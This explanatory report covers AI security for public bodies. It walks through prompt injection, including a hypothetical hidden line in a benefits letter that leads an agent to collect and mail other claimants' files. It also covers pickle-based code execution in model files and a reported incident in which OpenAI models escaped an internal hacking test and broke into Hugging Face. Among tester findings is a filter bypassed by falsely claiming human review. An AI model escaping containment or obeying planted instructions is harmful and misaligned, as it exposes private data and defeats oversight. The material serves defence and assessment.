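When a clerk asks the benefits office's agent to summarise a letter, the wrapper (the ordinary software around the model) joins the request and the letter into one input. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the prompt, d is the data, and || means that d follows directly after p. The model predicts each token from everything before it. It processes a request in the letter with the same weights as the clerk's request, and can only infer from the text which one to act on.

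Developers try to make this easier for the model. As *SecPO* (2026) explains, the wrapper can put the letter in a separate message marked as untrusted, and the developer can train the model on simulated attacks until it follows only the trusted part. But the model learns to do this from training examples, so it may fail on inputs unlike them.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that shared-embedding models cannot prevent prompt injection perfectly. They represent trusted and untrusted text in the same way internally, so they cannot reliably recover where text came from. The untrusted text also feeds into the computation that determines what the model does next. Training covers only a finite number of the infinitely many ways an attacker can word the same order. The proof applies only to designs that lack an enforced separation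 between trusted and untrusted text.

### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the office's web portal finds a claim by taking the surname a visitor types and pasting it into an SQL query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead could change the query so that it returns every claim in the database. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the query before adding the surname. The database then treats the visitor's text as a surname, whatever it contains.

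According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Simon Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection when he named it in 2022. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison dangerous. David C, one of its technical directors, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model doesn't make this distinction, because it only ever predicts the "next token". Security staff who remember fixing SQL injection may expect an equivalent fix for prompt injection, but there may never be one.

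David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Ordinary software can be fixed to prevent this, but on this view a language model will always be vulnerable. Designers should therefore limit what a confused model can do, and an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task.

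### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instructions and the user is usually a victim. The third party may only be able to send the AI system a document, with no other access to it.

Researchers test jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections differently. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful aims and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. A test of indirect injection checks whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as forwarding an email. Forwarding an email is normally harmless, so a model that refuses every request for dangerous information can still be hijacked.

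In an intermediate case, usually called direct prompt injection, an applicant might type a message into the office's public chatbot to make it reveal the operator's confidential instructions. The applicant is both the user and the attacker, but the target is the office's rules rather than the developer's.

### A hidden line in a letter

Suppose a fraudster applies for an allowance and uploads a medical letter with one line of white text on a white background. In that line, the fraudster instructs the AI agent reading the letter to collect other claimants' files and send them to an outside address.

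A clerk asks the agent to process the day's uploads. The wrapper extracts the letter's text, including the white line, and passes it to the model. If the model treats the line as part of the job, it calls the file-search tool. The wrapper runs the search, because the agent has permission to open every file, and returns the results. The model then calls the mail tool. Finally, the clerk receives an accurate message that the letter has been processed. The fraudster never logged in to the office's internal systems, and the agent had permission for every action in the logs.

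*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration of the first steps of a prompt injection attack. Howard gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz whose text included a problem that was invisible on the page, and both solved the hidden problem. This shows only that hidden text can reach a model and change its work. A model might well refuse a harmful instruction, such as one to mail out medical files.

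### Three conditions for serious harm

Data theft of this kind requires an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward a user's messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing which of them use an agent.

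Removing any one of the conditions stops the theft. The office could give the agent access only to the file of the claimant who sent the letter, so there would be no other files to steal. It could have clerks read the letters and use the agent only on internal records. Or it could remove the agent's mail tool, though it would also have to block web access, because the agent could send out stolen data as part of a web address.

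Some attacks need only two of the conditions. To redirect a payment, the fraudster needs an agent that reads untrusted letters and can change bank details, but no private data has to leave the office. Even if an agent cannot take actions, an attacker could make it write a misleading summary that a clerk then relies on.

### Defences and what they cost

Training makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions, and it hardly changes the clerk's work if the model stays as capable as before. But the office cannot tell which wordings of those instructions still work.

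Filters check documents before the model acts on them. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword their instructions endlessly. Recent attacks may not contain any suspicious phrases. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people.

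Filters also stop harmless documents. For example, a filter might flag a claimant's letter that says, "Please disregard my previous letter and use my new address." *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes NotInject, a test set that measures this kind of mistake using harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of the office's backlog of 50,000 documents, clerks would have to read 500 of them.

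Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. David C recommends a simple version in which a model has no more privileges than a person while processing that person's text. The idea came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading an applicant's letter could then change only what the applicant could change. This would have prevented the theft in the example, but it would also stop the agent from comparing the letter with other claims, which might be how the office catches duplicate applications.

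Human approval works for rare and important actions, such as a change of bank details that a clerk confirms by telephone. It works less well for hundreds of routine actions a day, because clerks may start approving them without looking. The clerk also needs to see the exact action, since a hijacked agent could describe it misleadingly.

The most ambitious defences build the separation between instructions and data into the system's design. StruQ does this partly within the model, by putting the two in separate channels and training the model to obey only the instruction channel. CaMeL uses software outside the model to work out the permitted steps from the trusted request and limit how untrusted data can affect them. In the benefits office, the software could derive a fixed plan from the clerk's request: read the letter, extract the date and diagnosis, and enter them in this claimant's file.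 The letter could still supply a false diagnosis, but it could not add a step that sends mail.

Another system, Fides, labels information to track whether it is confidential and whether it can be trusted. The labels carry over from what the agent reads to what it writes. If one untrusted letter makes everything the agent writes afterwards count as untrusted, the agent may soon be unable to do much. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* mentions research on less strict labelling that reduces this loss of usefulness.

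### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Its authors include staff of AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and show no sign of it in its final answer.

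Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. One attack template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and against nine models. The contestants had an advantage over the fraudster with the letter because they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but the fraudster could upload many letters.

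How often prompt injection succeeds in tests depends heavily on the quality of the attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that used very strong attacks. They succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so an average rate is a poor guide to the risk for any particular agent.

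Attack success also depends on the type of task. In tests involving privileged messages and legal filings, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks meant to send confidential email to the wrong person succeeded up to 88.2% of the time against the older GPT-5.2. The rate for one open-weight model was lower than for the GPT models, at 30.9%, but only because it often missed the planted text in long inputs.

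Newer models are more resistant to prompt injection. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks from an updated Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1. For most models from other developers, the figure was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic also published tests with and without its filters for injected instructions. In the browser test, the filters ran alongside a second safeguard that blocks dangerous actions.

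| Tests of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without these safeguards | Successful attempts with them | Scenarios with at least one success despite them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding test was deliberately harsh, with an attacker that had trained on the same 40 scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. Without the injection filters, the attacker succeeded only after a different safeguard, meant to block help with cyberattacks, had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A public buyer should therefore ask which models might process its documents, because the model named in the contract may not be the only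 one.

Anthropic's results do not include how often its injection filters interrupt legitimate work, so the office cannot compare the filters' benefit with the harm of stopping genuine letters.

### A flaw in a deployed assistant

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. OpenAI's own automated attacker later found a way to hijack the agent. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the agent went through the inbox for a routine task, it sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI responded with a security update that included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it.

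Fortune (2025) reports that several outside researchers manipulated Atlas with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link, and that the browser company Brave disclosed a flaw in a rival product, Perplexity's Comet.

Criminals have also begun to plant instructions for AI agents in websites and emails. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails found by another company, Barracuda, that targeted both people and their AI assistants. These discoveries are good evidence that criminals are trying prompt injection, but they do not show that any agent followed the instructions.

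### The guidance from six cybersecurity agencies

On 1 May 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents. The version on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

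The guidance recommends most of the defences above, including injection filters, least privilege and human approval of high-impact actions. It adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is required, because a planted instruction could otherwise cause the agent to treat approval as unnecessary. It also advises organisations to give agents limited access at first and expand it gradually.

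One of its examples resembles that of the benefits office. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then modifies contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because the agent acts under a trusted identity.

The agencies also doubt that organisations can test agents well enough. They warn that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until methods improve, they advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

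Read literally, this advice rules out the office's agent, because medical letters are sensitive and a wrong change to a file can stop somebody's income. The office could still use an agent to sort uploads by type or flag missing pages, as long as the agent had no access to claimants' files and could not send anything. The guidance is not binding, but an office that ignored it would have to justify that decision after a breach.

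### Can prompt injection be solved?

In July 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier called preventing prompt injection "impossible in the general case", but noted rapid progress in specific cases. A reader commenting on his post, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), objected that the paper he cited was about jailbreaks and that models with a different architecture might separate trusted from untrusted text. The proof about shared representations is compatible with this objection because it covers only models that don't enforce such a separation, and its conclusion recommends changing the architecture.

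OpenAI has also said that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But according to Gizmodo, the company added that finding and fixing attacks quickly can keep reducing the real-world risk.

The best evidence that defenses against prompt injection work comes from browser tests. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. In September's test of 110 scenarios, no attacks on the same model succeeded with all safeguards on, though attacks succeeded in seven scenarios without them. However, Anthropic had reused attacks developed against an older model for the September test. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 110 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%. Successful browser attacks may have become rare, but when the stronger automated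 attacker targeted Opus 5 in coding tasks, it succeeded in all 40 scenarios despite the filters.

A more achievable goal is to keep a hijacked model from doing serious damage. If the office gives its agent no means of sending anything, the agent cannot mail a file, however the model responds to a letter. Such restrictions also limit what the agent can be used for, so the practical disagreement is about how much freedom an agent needs to be worth having.

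A better architecture would not remove this trade-off entirely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem and asks whether current definitions of that separation capture what makes an injection harmful. Letters to a benefits office often contain legitimate requests, such as a request to write to a new address. An agent that ignored all of them would be useless, so it has to judge which requests the sender is entitled to make. A letter can also mislead without giving any instructions. If it falsely states that a claimant has changed banks, even an agent that perfectly separated instructions from data might record the new account number, so the office would still need to telephone the claimant to confirm the change.

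## Flaws in the software around models and in code written by AI

Attackers can break into an AI system through faults in the software that stores, loads and connects its model, without changing any of the model's answers. A hijacked agent, by contrast, misuses tools that work as designed.

### The AI supply chain

An AI system's supply chain is everything the system depends on that other people make or run. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance that cybersecurity agencies from eight countries updated in March 2026, divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

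At the benefits office, the contractor trains the fraud model with a free library (a package of ready-made code) on rented computers, then sends the office a file containing the finished model. The office's agent depends on a language model hosted by the model's provider and on connectors, small programs that link the agent to the mail server and the claims database. An attacker who controls one of these parts may be able to reach the others. The guidance cites a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining software without knowing it.

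Many developers get models and data sets from the website Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

### How loading a model can run code

A model's weights are only numbers, but developers often save models in Python's pickle format, which can store almost any object from a program. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and the loading software carries them out in order. The instructions can fetch functions by name and call them, which a legitimate file does to reassemble the model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious file that instead calls the function for sending commands to the operating system and gives it the attacker's command.

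The command runs while the file loads, before anyone gives the model an input. If the contractor's employee loaded such a file on the machine that holds past claims, the command would run with the employee's permissions and could copy the claims.

Safer formats remove this ability. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only weight values, so a file cannot call a function. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories (project folders) that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures suggest that new projects use safer formats more often, but they don't show that old pickle files have disappeared. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version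 beside it.

A restricted loader offers some protection to people who still need pickle files, because it blocks calls to functions outside an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used AI library, now uses such a loader by default. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that this loader could not open. Some other libraries turn the protection off so their models will load.

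Scanners inspect model files before anyone loads them. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. With false alarms that frequent, staff may start to ignore the warnings. AI libraries can also open some kinds of packaging that scanners cannot, and PickleScan and two other scanners failed to scan any of the test files packaged this way. The researchers' own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in a test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The researchers built that test set themselves, so the scanner might do worse against attackers who have studied it.

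A safe file format such as safetensors protects the computer that loads the file, but it doesn't make the model trustworthy. A backdoor in the weights consists of numbers, and safetensors stores them unchanged, like any other weights.

### Signed inventories of components

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published voluntary guidance on the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems. The list should include each model's producer, the earlier model it was fine-tuned from, its data sets, and the outside services with which the system exchanges data. It should also include a hash of each model (a short fingerprint computed from the file) and the digital signature of the list's author.

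If someone replaced the fraud model on its way from the contractor, the hash of the delivered file would not match the one in the list. If a researcher announced a flaw in a library, the office could also search its lists for that library instead of asking every supplier.

A matching hash and a valid signature show only that nobody has changed the file since the supplier signed it. If a corrupt investigator had poisoned the training data, the contractor would sign the model without knowing it was poisoned. The office also cannot compute a hash for its agent's closed model because it never receives the weights, so it has to trust the provider to report any changes.

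### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face through the software that processes uploaded data sets. The company first described the breach on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the detailed timeline that the company gave on 27 July.

The intruder exploited two flaws in the program that loads data sets. HDF5, a file format for scientific data, lets a data set refer to contents stored in another file. The intruder's data set referred to files on Hugging Face's server, and the loader returned them, including secret access tokens and the loader's source code. To exploit the second flaw, the intruder put code in a template, a text with gaps for a program to fill in, and the server ran the code. From there, the intruder collected more credentials and moved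 into several internal clusters of computers and the company's source-code systems.

OpenAI (2026) later found that its own AI models had carried out the intrusion after escaping from an internal test of their hacking ability.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the intruder read was five data sets, apparently connected with the test, though the intruder also read operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or data sets, and found its published software packages clean. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if the intruder published no unauthorised package, they may have been able to. The clean packages offer customers some reassurance, but the company had to treat every system the intruder reached as unsafe.

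Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, so the credentials in the logs also stayed within the company. It advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. Public agencies could face the same problem, and an agency that may use only approved software would need to get the model approved in advance.

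### When an AI model writes the code

A security flaw in code written by AI is an ordinary software bug, which a programmer can fix. But if a model tends to leave out security checks, that tendency is a learned behaviour, so fixing one program doesn't make the next one it writes any safer.

Models can also write less secure code when the user appears to work for the government, as in the Booz Allen tests of Chinese models. A general benchmark could miss this because its prompts may never mention a government office. An agency could test for it by having a model write the same programs with and without the agency's name in the prompt, then having reviewers check both sets without knowing which is which.

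A fair comparison between AI tools and human programmers must use the same tasks and programming language, because some languages prevent errors that others allow. It must also account for how much code each produces. Suppose an agency's programmers write 10,000 lines a month with one security flaw per 1,000 lines, and reviewers can find and fix eight flaws a month. Two of the ten flaws reach the public. If an AI tool halves the rate of flaws but raises output to 50,000 lines a month, the code contains 25 flaws. If reviewers still fix eight, 17 reach the public.

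A public body that adopts AI-written code therefore needs to review more code as it produces more, or limit how much new code it deploys. AI can do some of the reviewing. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages, and OpenAI reported them to JFrog.

### How suppliers number and fix software flaws

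Researchers usually report a software flaw to the supplier privately, so that the supplier can prepare a fix before attackers learn about it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide written with the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, advises suppliers to publish a reporting policy, assess each report, fix the flaw and assign it a CVE identifier. According to SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*, suppliers should aim to acknowledge and assess a report within two to three business days. CISA's guide also advises against silent fixes, which leave customers unaware that they were exposed.

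*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight CVE entries. Administrators can compare that version number with the one on their own servers to see whether they need the update.

The process works poorly for weaknesses in a model's behaviour. Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that, when hidden in a letter, makes the office's agent open other claimants' files. The provider may struggle to confirm the report, because the sentence works only some of the time. It can train the model to ignore that sentence, but a reworded version may still work, so the provider cannot point to a version of the model in which the weakness is fixed. The sentence may also work on other companies' models, which the provider cannot fix. Nor can the provider tell how serious the weakness is without knowing how customers use the model.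 The sentence would do much more harm through an agent that can open every file than through one that only sorts mail.

In *From bugs to bypasses*, published on 2 September 2025, the UK's NCSC and AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how far the existing process could be adapted, concentrating on ways around the safeguards of advanced models, such as jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. They broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to report such bypasses, including bounty programmes that pay for reports. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* explains that their advice drew on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

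Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the recommendations. A developer should define what counts as a successful bypass, deal with the weaknesses it already knows about before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. The NCSC and AISI warned that sorting reports could be a lot of work and that a programme doesn't necessarily make a model more secure. They left open how to judge severity when the use is unknown, how companies should cooperate on attacks that work across several models, and how much to publish. Deciding whether to publish is harder for a bypass than for an ordinary bug, because customers may have no patch to install and attackers can copy the prompt at once.

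Almost a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. They wrote that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so better reporting would help even though it cannot remove the underlying weakness.

The benefits office needs a way to receive reports too. NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* recommends a secure web form that is easy to find and accepts anonymous reports. A clerk who discovered that colleagues were selling wording that lowers fraud scores could report them through the form without giving a name. The office would then have to decide whether to tell the contractor, whose other customers may use similar models.

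### Is AI security mostly ordinary cybersecurity?

Some security practitioners think that securing AI systems is mostly ordinary computer security, and most known attacks support this view. The Hugging Face intruder was a group of AI models, but it got in through a file loader and a template and then used stolen credentials. Elastic, which sells attack-detection software, called the path familiar and said that its rules already cover such behaviour. Kellas and colleagues report that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, so they attack the computer that loads them rather than another model. In 2023, Musser and colleagues found that attacks on machine learning itself had mostly occurred in research settings. An agency with little money would do well to start by updating its software, protecting its passwords and restricting permissions.

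But the known attacks are a skewed sample, because attacks on models are harder to detect. Security staff are trained to recognise the traces of an intruder running commands on a server, but when a fraudster words a claim to lower its fraud score, the only evidence is the claim form. The workshop behind the 2023 report expected attacks on models to be most common where they offer clear financial or strategic benefits, and a model that helps decide who gets paid is an obvious target.

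The larger objection is that repairing software does not change what a model has learned. Hugging Face closed the two flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials, so attackers could no longer use the same data set to get in. The benefits office could do the same on every server it owns, but the fraudster's wording would still work because it exploits the model's learned behavior.

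CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, alignment being the work of getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The behaviour that led to the breach had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. JFrog's update closed one way out of the test but could not change how the models behaved when they found another.

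Ordinary security measures can limit the damage from learned weaknesses. For example, the office can block its agent from sending mail. But these measures don't show how easily an applicant can fool the fraud model or whether the model has a backdoor. Someone has to test the model to find out, and a security team that has worked only on servers and networks may not know how.

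## How an AI system's security is assessed

A security assessment is a reasoned finding, based on tests and documents, about how well a system withstands the attacks described in a stated threat model. But if the benefits office asked suppliers to assess its agent, it might receive any of five different services, because people use "assessment" for work with different purposes.

### Five activities

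| Activity | Question it answers | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What can the model do? | Testers measure how accurately the model reads medical letters, or whether it could write working attack code |
| Red teaming | Can a determined attacker make the system misbehave? | Testers upload letters with hidden instructions and try to obtain other claimants' files |
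| Penetration testing | Can an intruder break into the computers and software? | Testers look for unpatched servers and for flaws in the web portal |
| Audit | Does the organisation follow the procedures it should? | An auditor checks who labelled past claims and who holds copies of the fraud model |
| Certification | Has an independent body confirmed that a product or organisation meets a published standard? | The office asks the contractor for a certificate before signing |

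Capability evaluations often measure how well a model can hack, so they are easy to mistake for tests of the model's own security. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, covers an open-weight Chinese model. In one of its benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), models try to build attacks on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. These scores indicate how useful each model would be to a hacker, but not how easily a hidden line in a letter could hijack it. CAISI tested hijacking separately.

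An audit can uncover problems that attacking the model would not reveal, such as a contractor's failure to record which investigator labelled which claim. But checking records does not test the model, even if the records are perfect. Certification does not test it either if the standard covers only procedures. A certificate of this kind also differs from the certified robustness of some image models, which is a mathematical proof about individual decisions.

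Combining penetration testing with red teaming can reveal flaws that either method would miss alone. In July 2025, OpenAI worked with CAISI to look for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) explains that CAISI studied the design through early access and later attacked the released product. CAISI's team found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. They then got past those protections by hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

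A penetration tester working alone might have reported those two vulnerabilities as harmless. The account comes from OpenAI, whose product had the flaws, and the company did not state how many attempts the 50% figure is based on. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings.

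### What testers can reach

Testers who can use a system only through its interface, as a customer does, can prove that an attack works, but they have a poor basis for concluding that no attack works. The provider may limit their queries, and they often cannot tell why an attack failed. The model may have resisted it, or a filter may have caught one phrase that an attacker could easily reword.

A tester who has the model's weights can compute gradients, search for backdoor triggers and attempt as many attacks as their computers allow. Access to the training data lets them look for poisoned records and check whether the model has memorised any of the data. To find out what a hijacked model could do to claimants, they also need access to the system as the office runs it, including its tools, permissions, filters and clerks.

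CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow planted malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

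A ratio of 12 to 1 could describe rates of 6% and 0.5% or rates of 60% and 5%, and the difference would matter to a buyer. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports the rates for one of the attacker's aims, sending out one-time login codes. Agents using DeepSeek's R1 tried to do this in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models.

Ticong also reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of using the developers' services. That cannot be true of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are secret. The results for DeepSeek's models therefore describe copies that an organisation runs itself, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. In the later GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI warned that tests of the developer's service might give different results, especially on security. It tested the closed US models with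 their providers' filters on and the open-weight models without added filters, because that is how users would normally run each. This fairly compares what a buyer would get, but it doesn't separate the effect of the models from that of the filters.

The DeepSeek evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". This political purpose is a good reason to check the method, but small choices in the test can't explain a gap between 94% and 8%. CAISI has also reported a result favourable to a Chinese developer, finding that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models.

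Developers of closed models sometimes give government testers far more access than customers get. For tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could examine others separately. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers the scores from its filters, which helped them refine their attacks. They found that, in early versions, text could bypass the filter entirely by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* lists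 training data among the things the companies shared, but neither company's own list mentions it.

Giving testers deep access can make a system look weaker than it would be in practice. For UK AISI's tests, OpenAI suspended its usual bans on suspicious accounts. Towards the end of the tests, UK AISI developed an attack that beat all the safeguards, but doing so set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing it. A report on such tests should state what access each successful attack required.

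### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose a red team uploads 300 letters with hidden instructions and the office's agent obeys none of them. If each letter independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. If p were higher, at least one letter would succeed more than 95% of the time, so the team can be 95% confident that p is no more than about 1%. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same upper limit.

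A fraudster can upload more than one letter, however. If each letter has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring that below 1%, the office would have to cut the success rate to about 0.01% per letter. Showing this by testing would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

These calculations are valid only if the attempts are independent, which is rarely the case. The red team might have written only 10 letters and uploaded each one 30 times. If the agent always treats the same letter in the same way, the team has only 10 independent results, and the 95% limit rises from 1% to 26%.

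An average success rate can also hide differences between agents. A rate of 1% could mean that every agent obeys one letter in 100, or that one agent in ten obeys a tenth of the letters and the rest obey none. In the second case, a fraudster with 100 letters would almost certainly succeed against the vulnerable agent and would fail against the others. An office that knows only the average cannot tell which kind of agent it has. NIST argues in its report AI 800-3 that evaluations of language models are statistically sounder when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model to analyse the results. Doing so would force them to state their assumptions about such differences.

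### Attackers who adapt

A limit calculated from failed attacks applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, but a real attacker who fails will try something else. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* measured how much difference this makes. It was published in January 2025, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

The testers used AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests in simulated environments for office work, travel, messaging and banking. Their agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

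Staff from the US institute and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back, so that success would not depend on quirks of the tasks used in development. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments without being adapted to them. The model and its success rates are long out of date, but a buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the model was.

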